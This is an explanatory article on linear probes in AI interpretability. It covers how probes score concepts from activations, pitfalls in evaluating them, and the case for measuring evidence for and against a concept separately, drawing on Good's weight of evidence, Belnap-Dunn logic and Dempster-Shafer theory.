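# Separating evidence for a concept from evidence against it in AI interpretability probes

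## How a probe infers a concept from activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept, such as the truth of a statement or the sentiment of a review, from the numbers a neural network computes internally. The network stays fixed while the probe learns. Probes are among the most widely used tools of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how their internal workings produce their outputs. A probe usually returns a single signed number, which is high when the concept seems present and low otherwise. A high number is fairly easy to interpret, but a low one is harder because it can result from several different situations.

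### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer of a transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, as two additions:

h′ = h_old + Attn(h_old)

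h_new = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn is the attention step, which brings in information from other token positions. MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately. Each step takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it, so the vector after any layer equals the starting vector plus the outputs of all the steps so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and token position.

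Even small models produce many activations. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed a model with 16 layers, each of which produces a vector of 2,048 numbers for every token, so a ten-token sentence produces 160 vectors. A researcher has to decide which to use. Reblitz-Richardson averaged the vectors across tokens at each layer and trained a separate probe per layer. Other researchers use only the last token.

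Individually, the 2,048 numbers may not represent kindness or anything else a person could name. A linear probe is therefore trained to find a concept direction, a vector in the same space along which the activations of kind sentences differ from those of other sentences.

### Two ways to fit a linear probe

To build a probe for kindness, a researcher collects sentences, labels the kind ones 1 and the rest 0, runs them all through the model and records the activations. The probe computes a score, w·h + b, by multiplying each number in an activation h by its weight in w, adding up the products and adding a constant b.

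Logistic regression turns the score into a probability:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The probe converts a score s into p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the probability of label 1. A score of 0 gives 0.5, a score of 2 gives about 0.88, and a score of −2 gives about 0.12. When the score is 2, the remaining 0.12 is the probability of label 0, whose meaning depends on which examples the researcher gave that label. Training adjusts w and b until the labelled examples receive probabilities close to their labels. Each example changes the weights in proportion to the gap between its label and the current p, so sentences the probe already classifies well hardly change them.

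The other standard method needs no training loop. It takes the average activation of the kind sentences, m₁, and the average of the rest, m₀, and uses the difference as the direction: w = m₁ − m₀. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of truth probes on medical questions, places the boundary halfway between the two averages, so b = −w·(m₁ + m₀)/2. For example, if activations have only two numbers, with m₁ = (3, 1) and m₀ = (1, 1), then w = (2, 0) and b = −4, and a new activation of (3, 5) scores 6 − 4 = 2. The second number doesn't affect the score because both groups have the same average there.

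Putting that 2 through the sigmoid as well gives 0.88, which is a legitimate probability when the two groups are equally common and scatter around their averages in the same round cloud of unit variance. Difference of means and logistic regression then share a formula. Real activations rarely meet these conditions, so a difference-of-means score is safer as a ranking than as a probability. As a ranking it can do very well. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) computed a direction for correct answers from fifty labelled questions, and logistic regression on the same examples came within 2.1 percentage points of the direction's accuracy for every model and task compared.

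### How to tell whether the probe works

Reblitz-Richardson's probes each had 2,049 adjustable parameters and 64 training sentences. With so many more parameters than examples, a probe can usually separate its training set perfectly even if the labels are random. Accuracy therefore has to be measured on sentences that weren't used in training. Reblitz-Richardson held out eight pairs per concept, or sixteen sentences, so each mistake lowers accuracy by about six percentage points.

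Accuracy also depends on where the boundary lies, whereas AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on how the scores rank the examples. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example outscores a randomly chosen negative one, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses it in this form to pick the best layer for a probe. Suppose three kind sentences score 2.0, 0.5 and −0.3, and three other sentences score 0.1, −1.0 and −2.0. With the boundary at zero, the probe classifies four of the six correctly. The kind sentence scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Reversing the sign of every score would give 0.11. An AUROC near 0 therefore indicates a reversed signal, in which the scores rank almost every pair the wrong way round and flipping their signs corrects the ranking. At 0.5, the ranking carries no information.

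In a small sample, chance can make a signal look reversed. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, had a language model break up biographies containing an altered year, and compared 108 claims that restored the true year with 62 that copied the false one. At the final layer, randomly drawn directions mostly had AUROCs between 0.09 and 0.91 on this contrast, so an AUROC of 0.15 there would be unremarkable. Held-out accuracy can also mislead. Yen's training data came in pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split put one half of a pair in training and the other in the test set, the probe matched the test example to its near-twin and returned the twin's label, which was the wrong one. Accuracy at one layer fell to 0.244, and keeping the pairs together raised it to 0.56.

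AUROC has a more basic limitation when the goal is to separate evidence for a concept from evidence against it. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the AUROC, so a probe can rank sentences perfectly while giving all of them, including the cruel ones, positive scores. A good AUROC therefore doesn't show that zero on the probe's scale is neutral, or that a negative score is evidence against the concept.

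### Four states with one label

The label 0 in the kindness example could cover any of these sentences.

| State | Sentence | Bearing on kindness |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "She laughed at the boy for crying." | Evidence of cruelty, which excludes kindness |
| Negation | "What she did was not kind." | A denial, which leaves open what the act was instead |
| Absence | "The train leaves at noon." | No sign of kindness, and nothing that could be kind |
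| Insufficient information | "She handed him an envelope." | A gift or an eviction notice; the sentence does not settle it |

Philosophers have long separated the top two rows. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015), "kind" and "cruel" are contraries, because an act can be neither but cannot be both. "Kind" and "not kind" are contradictories, because exactly one of them holds. Aristotle thought that a thing of the wrong sort to have a property, such as the number 7 with respect to whiteness, is neither white nor not-white. On that view, the timetable in the train example is neither kind nor not-kind. In the envelope example, the act may well have been kind, but the reader cannot tell.

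People often say "not kind" when they mean "unkind", but there is experimental evidence that readers still distinguish a negated adjective from its antonym. Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024), in *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, tracked the cursor as 78 people placed phrases such as "really not good" on a scale between two antonyms. For negated phrases, the cursor first drifted towards the plain adjective, turned towards the antonym about 700 milliseconds after the adjective appeared, and stopped short of where people put the antonym itself. A language model may well handle negation differently from human readers, but the result is a good reason not to label "not kind" as "cruel" in a dataset.

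A logistic probe trained with all four sentences under label 0 learns to lower all four scores together. If it was trained only on kind and neutral sentences, training did not determine its scores for cruel ones, which depend on where they happen to fall along w. The positive label can also contain a mixture. One of Reblitz-Richardson's probes separates sentences tagged with the moral category "care/harm" from matched neutral ones. The tag covers both care and harm, so a low score suggests that the topic is absent and is not evidence of harm.

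### What a successful probe shows

If the kindness probe gets 95% of held-out sentences right, the activations contain information that a weighted sum can use to separate those sentences. Even this conclusion needs a check, because a probe can reach high accuracy by memorising which words go with which label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. The standard check is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels, which is called a control task, and subtract its accuracy from the real probe's. A large difference suggests that the probe's success comes from the activations and not from its capacity to memorise.

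A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, because activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer draws on. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses but not as evidence about causes. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing the activations and observing the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality*, with a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized Google model instructed to answer factual questions falsely. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features, to find which features the probe weighted heavily and which the model's True/False answer was sensitive to. The two sets overlapped by about 12%. Removing sixteen features common to both flipped 13% of the answers, and removing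 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped about 6%, compared with 1% for random features.

Across 800 statements, removing the sixteen shared features flipped 86 answers from True to False and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the removal of evidence for True. But they measured the model's score for "True" minus its score for "False", which would also have fallen if they had added evidence for False.

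A probe's high accuracy also doesn't establish that the model stores the concept as one direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects counterexamples to the view that every concept has its own direction: some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and numbers in a spiral. Low accuracy doesn't establish that the model lacks a linear representation of the information, because the probe may be using the wrong labels. In a model trained on moves of the board game Othello, linear probes for white and black pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%, because the model represented the pieces linearly in those terms.

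*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) directly tests what a linear probe's success shows about a network. It starts from a known mathematical result that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of the input from a wide enough network with random weights, even though that network has learned nothing. In a simulation with two hidden quantities, the quantities were as easy to decode from an untrained network about 100 units wide as from a trained one. The paper therefore adds three tests. The first predicts the activations from the hidden quantities and measures how much of the activations' variation they account for. The second checks whether the quantities line up with the activations' main directions of variation. The third trains a probe on one style of image and applies it to another.

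Kutluozen and colleagues then tested real image models on computer-drawn scenes in which they knew the position of every person and animal. A linear probe recovered the positions from the activations of DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, with an R² of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. The positions explained only 18% of the variation in the activations, compared with 2% for an untrained copy of the network. The probe transferred partly between styles, and its correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 on a second version of the activations. Training had therefore added real structure, though far less than one would expect if the activations were organized along neat axes. They conclude that probe accuracy is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation".

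The paper's standard is demanding because it requires the probed quantities to dominate the activations. Kindness would account for a tiny share of a language model's activations even if the model represented it along a single clean direction, and the paper acknowledges that its measures undercount such concepts. It also reports no tests on language models. Two narrower points still apply to the kindness probe: its accuracy means little until someone has run the same probe on an untrained network, and high accuracy does not establish the shape of the underlying representation.

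Whatever that shape is, the probe reduces it to one number. A score of −2 might come from the laughter at the crying boy, the flat denial or the train. A score of 0 might come from the envelope, or from a sentence in which a kind act and a cruel one cancel out. We can't tell from the score alone which of these produced it, but the activations might still contain that information.

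## What it means for evidence for and against to be independent

A probe would have to return two numbers to distinguish the envelope sentence from one in which a kind act and a cruel one cancel out. These are support, the evidence for kindness, and opposition, the evidence against it, each of them zero or more. An ordinary probe's score corresponds to the balance, which is support minus opposition. In standard probability theory the second number is redundant, so anyone who wants to measure both has to explain why two numbers could still tell a reader more than one.

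### The argument for a single number

The statistician I. J. Good used a measure of evidence in wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing and went on writing about it for half a century. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, a survey for a 1983 conference, defines the weight that evidence e lends to a hypothesis h as

W(h : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | not-h) ]

The fraction compares how probable the evidence is if h is true with how probable it is if h is false. A positive weight is evidence for h, and a negative weight is evidence against it. Adding the weight to the log-odds of h before the evidence, log[P(h)/P(not-h)], gives the log-odds afterwards. A logistic probe's score, the s in sigmoid(s), is also a log-odds.

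Exchanging h and not-h turns the fraction upside down, which reverses the sign of its logarithm:

W(not-h : e) = −W(h : e)

A second instrument that measured the evidence for not-h would therefore give the same reading as the first, with the opposite sign. The resulting belief in h likewise determines the belief in not-h, because the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, an assumption known as complementarity.

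The definition follows from a few assumptions. Good assumes that the weight depends only on P(e | h) and P(e | not-h), and that the final probability of h depends only on the weight and the initial probability. The weight must then be an increasing function of the ratio P(e | h)/P(e | not-h). If weights must also add, that function has to be the logarithm, up to a choice of units.

Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable if the die is loaded, which gives about 3 decibans (Turing's unit, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the probability ratio) in favour of loading. Any other result is 4/5 as probable if the die is loaded, which gives about 1 deciban against. Good compares these weights of evidence to weights on the scales of Justice, with positive weights in one pan and negative weights in the other.

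Suppose someone rolls the die 411 times and gets 100 sixes. The sixes provide 301 decibans of evidence that the die is loaded, and the other 311 rolls provide 301.4 decibans against it. The balance is −0.4, so the odds that the die is loaded barely change. But a fair die would have produced about 69 sixes and the loaded one about 137, and 100 is roughly four standard deviations from either. The rolls are strong evidence that both hypotheses are wrong, which the balance alone doesn't show.

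A Bayesian would fix this by adding a third hypothesis, such as a die that lands on six a quarter of the time, rather than a second number. I think that is right for the die. It also suggests that a second number is useful when a yes-or-no question leaves out possibilities that matter. For example, "kind or not?" leaves out the possibility that a sentence describes both a kind act and a cruel one.

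A more serious problem is that the separate totals for and against depend on how the evidence is grouped, even though the net weight does not. Someone who treats all 411 rolls as a single piece of evidence gets one weight of −0.4 against and nothing for.

In *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, Good (2003) finds the idea of subtraction in Hume, who held that the stronger of two opposed arguments keeps only the force "which remains after deducting the inferior". Good also says that weights of evidence simply add when the pieces of evidence are statistically independent both if the hypothesis h is true and if it is false. Otherwise, the second piece's weight must be calculated given the first, so a piece counted twice has zero weight the second time.

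The numbers in an activation often carry overlapping information, so the individual terms of a probe's weighted sum are generally not weights of evidence in Good's sense, even if the sum estimates the log-odds well. Weight of evidence can still be useful for explaining predictions. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) built explanations based on it and gave them to machine-learning practitioners, who found them usable, although some struggled with the idea of a prior probability.

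### Logics that keep two records

Good asks how far the evidence should move a belief in h. The argument for two numbers starts instead from the question of what the available information contains, when that information may be incomplete or contradictory. The logicians Nuel Belnap and Michael Dunn developed a logic for this situation in the 1970s.

Klein, Majer and Rafiee Rad (2020), in *Probabilities with Gaps and Gluts*, present this logic as two separate valuations. One records whether there is evidence for a statement, the other whether there is evidence against it. Having no evidence for a statement is then different from having evidence against it. The pair can take four values:

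| Value | For | Against | Balance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| False only | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Neither (a gap) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both (a glut) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Negating a statement swaps the evidence for it with the evidence against it, so gaps and gluts stay the same. Evidence for "p and q" requires evidence for both parts, but evidence against either part is evidence against the whole. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement. In Belnap and Dunn's logic it doesn't, so contradictory reports about a hotel's noise level don't imply anything about its breakfast.

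Klein and colleagues add probabilities. Take 100 reviews and the statement "the hotel is quiet". Thirty reviews only affirm it, 20 only deny it, 40 don't mention noise, and 10 do both because the guest had one good night and one bad one. The chance that a random review contains evidence for quiet is 0.4, and the chance that it contains evidence against is 0.3. These add up to 0.7. In general,

P(for) + P(against) = 1 + conflict − uncertainty

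where conflict is the share of gluts (0.1 here) and uncertainty is the share of gaps (0.4). The four exclusive shares, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, do add up to one. The formula also has a consequence for anyone who tests two probes by adding their outputs. A sum of one doesn't establish complementarity, because gaps and gluts may be equally common.

This is consistent with Good, because the probabilities that Klein and colleagues assign to the underlying states are classical. "This review affirms that the hotel is quiet" has an ordinary negation, "this review does not affirm it", and the two probabilities add up to one. "This review denies it" is a third statement with its own probability. Good's symmetry applies to the truth of a claim and does not imply that records of affirmation and denial mirror each other. For a probe, the question is whether the activations encode the estimated truth of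 the claim or the records of affirmation and denial. A network that tracks only its best estimate of whether the hotel is quiet needs one number, but a network that has to continue a text summarising the reviews could use separate numbers for affirmation and denial.

The last two columns of the table correspond to ranking Belnap's four values by truth and by amount of evidence. *Paraconsistent Foundations for Probabilistic Reasoning, Programming and Concept Formation* (Goertzel, 2021) averages the pairs across many possible situations and converts the result into a strength and a confidence, which are graded versions of these two rankings.

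### Truth, falsity and indeterminacy

Neutrosophic logic, proposed by the mathematician Florentin Smarandache, goes further and uses three numbers. In *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Neutrosophy, Neutrosophic Logic, Neutrosophic Set*, Smarandache gives every statement a degree of truth (T), indeterminacy (I) and falsity (F). Each is a number between 0 and 1, or a range within those limits, and the three can add up to anything from 0 to 3. "Tomorrow it will be raining" might be 40% true, 50% indeterminate and 45% false. A neutrosophic set applies the same three values to membership, so an act could have one degree of membership in the set of kind acts and a separate degree of non-membership. Smarandache also distinguishes "Non-A" (whatever is not A, such as "not kind") from "Anti-A" (the opposite of A, such as "cruel").

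The formalism allows the freedom that a two-number probe needs, but two of its details are awkward here, one of which is negation. In the version Smarandache presents as the easiest, negation subtracts each of a statement's values from 1. The negation of a statement with no truth, falsity or indeterminacy is therefore fully true, fully false and fully indeterminate. Belnap and Dunn's swap of truth and falsity avoids this, and Smarandache does allow other definitions.

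Indeterminacy covers both missing and inconsistent information. *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) asked several OpenAI models to rate statements separately for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. Logical paradoxes and statements about which nobody has the relevant knowledge received the same average indeterminacy, 0.865. Ethical contradictions had the highest average truth (0.605) and falsity (0.470), and their three values added up to 1.605.

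Sums above one are weak evidence about how a model represents anything, because the prompt encourages them. *From Scalars to Tensors* (2026) includes two such prompts. One has an instruction that the three values are independent and need not sum to 1, and the other has an instruction that they must sum to 1. A model that follows instructions will produce "independent" values in the first case and complementary ones in the second. Measuring activations avoids that problem, and *Internal Verdicts Track Evidence* (2026) applies neutrosophic measures to a model's residual stream, as a later section describes.

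### Balance and total evidence

Total evidence is support plus opposition. Together with the balance it carries exactly the same information as the original pair. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *Signed Evidence Flow*, a method for auditing individual predictions, state the conversion in both directions:

balance = support − opposition, total = support + opposition

support = (total + balance)/2, opposition = (total − balance)/2

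The only restriction is that the total can't be smaller than the size of the balance, since neither support nor opposition can be negative. A balance of 2 could come from support of 2 and no opposition, or from support of 5 and opposition of 3. Both give a probability of 0.88, but the totals are 2 and 8. Opoku and Banahene express this difference as a conflict score, 1 − |balance|/total, which is 0 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. They prove that, for a logistic classifier, confidence determines conflict only if it also determines the total. The case for having a probe measure support and opposition separately therefore depends on whether the total contains useful information.

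Opoku and Banahene tested this on tables of medical, financial and other records, not on language models. They took the more confident half of a classifier's predictions and checked whether the conflict score helped predict which were wrong, after accounting for confidence and the spread of the contributions. It helped on seven of ten data sets not used to develop the method. The largest gain was 0.144 in AUROC, on a physics data set.

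The direction of the effect varied between data sets, however. On that data set, conflicted predictions were wrong more often. On a bank-marketing data set, the quarter of confident predictions with the least conflict had an error rate of 17.6%, compared with 0.7% for the quarter with the most. The paper suggests that a misspecified model can produce evidence that is consistent but wrong, though it doesn't claim to have shown this. So the total can be informative, but a high total with a small balance doesn't always mean that a prediction is less reliable.

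### Reading a logistic probe as a body of evidence

An ordinary logistic probe already contains candidate measures of support and opposition. Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, finds them by looking at the terms of the weighted sum before they cancel. Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to ordinary probability, divides one unit of belief among "yes", "no" and the undecided set "yes or no". The share assigned to each is called its mass.

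Denœux treats each feature of the input as one piece of evidence. For a probe, the features are the numbers in the activation h, and feature j contributes

c_j = w_j h_j + a_j

where the constants a_j add up to the probe's intercept b. Positive contributions count as evidence for "yes", and the negative ones as evidence for "no". Adding each group separately gives

w+ = the sum of the positive contributions

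w− = the sum of the sizes of the negative contributions

The probe's score is w+ − w−. In this theory, evidence of weight w for an answer gives that answer a mass of 1 − e^(−w) and leaves e^(−w) undecided, so the mass is 0 when w is 0 and approaches 1 as w grows. Weights for the same answer add up.

Dempster's rule then combines the evidence for "yes" with the evidence for "no" by multiplying masses. A product of "yes" and "undecided" goes to "yes", "no" and "undecided" go to "no", and two undecided masses stay undecided. The product of "yes" and "no" is contradictory. Its size is the degree of conflict,

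κ = (1 − e^(−w+))(1 − e^(−w−))

The rule discards this mass and divides the rest by 1 − κ so that it sums to one:

yes = (1 − e^(−w+)) e^(−w−) / (1 − κ)

no = (1 − e^(−w−)) e^(−w+) / (1 − κ)

undecided = e^(−w+ − w−) / (1 − κ)

To recover the probe's probability, Denœux computes how plausible each answer is, meaning its own mass plus the undecided mass. For "yes" this comes to e^(−w−)/(1 − κ), and for "no" to e^(−w+)/(1 − κ). Dividing the first by the sum of both gives

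p = e^(−w−) / (e^(−w−) + e^(−w+)) = sigmoid(w+ − w−)

This is the ordinary output of logistic regression. The masses contain one more degree of freedom than p does, as these four cases show:

| w+ | w− | Yes | No | Undecided | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.487 | 0.487 | 0.026 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.865 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.880 | 0.114 | 0.006 | 0.88 |

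With no evidence, all of the mass is undecided. With weights of 3 for and 3 against, about 0.49 of the mass goes to each answer and 0.03 remains undecided. The probe's output is 0.5 in both cases.

Denœux illustrates the difference with a logistic regression that predicts heart attacks among South African men from their age and LDL cholesterol. An age above about 50 and a cholesterol level above about 6.9 each count as evidence for a heart attack. A man close to both thresholds has a predicted probability near 0.5 because neither fact indicates much. A young man with very high cholesterol may get a similar probability because the two facts conflict. A doctor might want to order more tests for the first man and examine the second man's existing results more closely.

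A decision rule based on the masses declined to choose for 42% of the men and was wrong about 12%. The ordinary rule, which always chose, was wrong about 31%. Declining the cases closest to 0.5 would also have removed many errors, so these figures don't establish that the masses themselves helped.

Dempster's rule is controversial because it discards conflicting mass and scales up the rest. In the second row of the table, κ is 0.90, so the rule discards nine-tenths of the combined mass. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers* (2026) argues that this makes training unstable, since the rule's derivative contains the factor 1/(1 − κ)², which is already about 106 in this example. The paper instead uses Ronald Yager's 1987 rule, which moves the conflicting mass to "undecided". On the same example, Yager's rule gives 0.05 to each answer and 0.91 to "undecided". This rule is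 stable, but on its own it makes strong conflict look much like ignorance, so the paper's network needs additional structure to distinguish them. Whichever rule a researcher prefers, reporting w+ and w− themselves is safer.

A bigger difficulty is that training fits only p, which depends only on w+ − w−, so it cannot determine the total. Denœux points out that the constants a_j are not identifiable, because any set with the right sum gives the same predictions. He resolves this with the principle of least commitment, choosing the constants that minimize the squared contributions over the training data. In effect, he measures each feature from its average and divides the remaining intercept equally among the features.

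This is a reasonable convention, but others give different answers. Suppose two features, measured from their averages, contribute +1 each, and the remaining intercept is −2. Denœux assigns −1 of the intercept to each feature, so both contributions become 0 and there is no evidence for or against. Opoku and Banahene also measure features from their averages, but they count the remaining intercept as a separate piece of evidence, so the same prediction has support of 2 and opposition of 2. Both conventions also tie "no evidence" to the average training example, so adding a thousand cruel sentences to the training set would change what counts as neutral.

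The decomposition can still be useful in practice. In *Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to four models that answer questions about images. They treated each number entering the model's final layer as evidence for or against each of that layer's outputs, and computed one measure of conflict and one of ignorance. Averaged over all models and tasks, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 0.81 for conflict, 0.78 for ignorance and 0.71 for the best existing method they compared.

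Conflict detected hallucinations better than ignorance did on average (0.76 versus 0.66), but ignorance did better on one of the four models, InternVL2.5 (0.77 versus 0.61). Ignorance was better at detecting images unlike the training data (0.95 versus 0.89). The ignorance measure depends only on the opposing evidence, so it is not simply a low total of evidence for and against.

### The split depends on the axes

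All these calculations assume that each number in an activation is a meaningful piece of evidence. For example, if a probe has weights (1, 1) and no intercept, the contributions from an activation of (3, −3) are +3 and −3, so w+ = w− = 3, which is the strongly conflicted case in the table.

If we turn the axes of the same plane by 45 degrees, the first new axis points along (1, 1) and the second along (−1, 1). The weights become (√2, 0) and the activation becomes (0, −3√2), so the contributions are √2 × 0 = 0 and 0 × (−3√2) = 0. The probe, the activation and the score are the same as before, but w+ and w− are now both 0, so changing the axes has turned strong conflict into a complete lack of evidence.

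The example is extreme, but the total depends on the choice of axes in ordinary cases too. For any probe and any activation, a researcher can choose one axis along the probe's direction. Only that axis contributes, so there is no conflict and the total equals the size of the score, which is the lowest possible total. Axes halfway between the probe's direction and the activation give the highest total, which is the length of the weight vector times the length of the activation. Other axes can give any total in between. In the example the limits are 0 and 6, and the two descriptions above reach both. An activation with thousands of numbers is usually far longer than its component along any one probe, so the range of possible totals is wide.

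The choice of axes is a practical problem for a transformer's residual stream. *ARO* (2026) describes an exact symmetry in transformers that use a common type of normalisation. Rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Separately trained models seem to end up with different axes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and found that their residual streams differed by what looked like random rotations. Support and opposition computed number by number in one of these models would have no counterpart in the others.

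Some evidence suggests that the standard coordinates are special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that certain coordinates behave differently from the rest, and tentatively attributed this to Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights during training. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also starts from the finding that the residual stream has no preferred axes before training but acquires some during it, and notes that earlier work identified these axes only by their unusual statistics, not by any function. An axis with unusually large values therefore may not correspond to a piece of evidence about kindness. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) adds a more specific reason to prefer some axes. A rotation stops being harmless where it meets a component that cannot rotate with it, such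 as a fixed output matrix.

Neurons inside the MLP are a better candidate. Each applies a nonlinear function to its own input, so rotating the neurons would change what the network computes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that these neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the learned features of sparse autoencoders, the other main candidate, which a later section covers.

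Some ambiguity remains even with good axes. If two numbers in the activation are always equal, the weights (1, 1) and (3, −1) give identical predictions. For an activation of (1, 1), the first set gives support of 2 and no opposition, while the second gives support of 3 and opposition of 1. A common penalty on large weights would favour the first set, and Denœux interprets that penalty as a rough form of least commitment.

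Researchers can avoid choosing axes by training two probes, one for evidence for the concept and one for evidence against it. Each score is then a complete weighted sum, which doesn't change when the activation and the weights rotate together. The labels determine what each probe measures, so researchers need to justify the labels instead of the axes.

### Four senses of independence

Researchers who call positive and negative evidence "independent" can mean at least four things. The rest of the discussion uses the names below.

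| Sense | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| No constraint on the sum | Support and opposition can both be high, or both low, for the same statement |
| Distinct directions | The concept directions for support and opposition are not exact opposites |
| Statistical independence | Across a given collection of texts, knowing one value gives no information about the other |
| Separate manipulability | An intervention can change one without the other, with the corresponding effect on the model's output |

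An unconstrained sum is the easiest property to arrange. Two separately trained probes have it by construction, as does a prompt that asks for free ratings. It is interesting only if the two values depart from being complementary in the right cases, with a low total for the timetable and a high total for the mixed review.

It also doesn't imply statistical independence. Suppose 45% of reviews only praise a hotel, 45% only criticise it, 5% do both and 5% do neither. The sum of praise and criticism can vary from review to review, but the two have a correlation of −0.8. That correlation depends partly on how people write reviews. The same two probes could have a correlation near zero on essays that weigh pros and cons, so any claim of statistical independence has to specify the texts. This statistical independence also differs from the condition in Good's work, which concerns separate pieces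 of evidence given the truth of the hypothesis.

Whether two probes have distinct directions is a question of geometry. If w_s is the direction for support and w_o the direction for opposition, the two scores for an activation h add up to (w_s + w_o)·h plus a constant. When the directions are exact opposites, w_s + w_o is zero, so the total is constant and the second probe is redundant. At any other angle the total can vary, but two probes trained on different samples will rarely be exact opposites even if the model has only one direction. The angle also doesn't determine how the scores are correlated. For example, if every activation in a data set is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), probes along the two axes are at right angles, but their scores always add up to one and have a correlation of −1.

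Separate manipulability is a causal property, meaning that one score can be changed without changing the other. If a person always closes the cold tap while opening the hot one, the readings are perfectly opposed, even though each tap can be turned on its own. With linear probes, a change that affects only one score is easy to find, provided the two directions lie along different lines. Let the support direction be w_s = (1, 0) and the opposition direction be w_o = (−0.6, 0.8). Adding w_s to an activation raises support by 1 but also lowers opposition by 0.6. Adding (1, 0.75) raises support by 1 and leaves opposition unchanged.

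That establishes control over the two scores, but the model may not use either of them. A causal test has to measure the model's output in a way that can show the two effects separately. A single difference between the scores for "True" and "False", as in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, can't do that. Reporting the probabilities of the two words wouldn't fully solve this, because a model's output probabilities sum to one, so raising one word's score lowers the probability of every other word. It is cleaner to compare each word's score with that of a neutral word, before the model converts scores into probabilities.

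## How the choice of negative examples defines "against"

A probe learns to give high scores to text that resembles its positive examples and low scores to text that resembles its negative examples, so the negative examples determine what a low score means. Two kindness probes trained on the same positive examples, at the same layer of the same model, could give a train timetable different scores if their negative examples differ.

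For the kindness probe, the negatives could be opposites (cruel acts), denials ("what she did was not kind"), unrelated text (the timetable) or a mixture. Cruel acts have the same topic as kind ones, so the probe can't separate them by topic and has to use which side of it a sentence is on. Denials also share the word "kind" with the positives, but they contain a "not" that most of the positives lack. Unrelated text differs from the positives in both topic and side, and the probe will use both.

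### A worked example

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first records whether a sentence is kind or cruel, and the second records whether it is about how people treat each other. Kind sentences average (2, 1), cruel ones (−2, 1) and unrelated ones (0, 0). The sentence "The leaflet defines kindness and cruelty" is on the topic but neither kind nor cruel, so its activation is (0, 1).

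A difference-of-means probe trained on kind and cruel sentences has the direction (2, 1) − (−2, 1) = (4, 0). If the negatives are unrelated sentences instead, the direction is (2, 1) − (0, 0) = (2, 1). If half the negatives are cruel and half are unrelated, they average (−1, 0.5) and the direction is (3, 0.5). The table gives the weighted sum w·h for each kind of sentence, before the probe adds its constant.

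| Negative examples | Direction | Kind | Cruel | On topic, no side | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel | (4, 0) | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrelated | (2, 1) | 5 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Half of each | (3, 0.5) | 6.5 | −5.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The first probe gives the leaflet and the timetable the same score because its direction has no topic component. The second probe gives them different scores, but it gives the leaflet a small positive score for kindness only because of its topic. The third probe's direction lies between the other two and depends on the proportions in the mixture of negatives. If only a tenth of the negatives were cruel, the direction would be (2.2, 0.9), close to that of the second probe.

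The constant also affects what a score means. For the first probe, the midpoint between the two averages gives a constant of 0, so a score of 0 means that a sentence takes neither side. For the second probe, the constant is −2.5, which lowers the timetable to −2.5 and the leaflet to −1.5. Someone who read every negative score as evidence against kindness would then count the train timetable as evidence against it.

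The second probe's low score for cruel sentences is also partly luck, since its training data included no cruel sentences. In a model where cruel sentences averaged (−0.25, 1), the same probe would give them 0.5 before adding the constant, which is higher than the timetable's score. A probe trained to separate a concept from unrelated text can therefore rank the concept's opposite above unrelated text.

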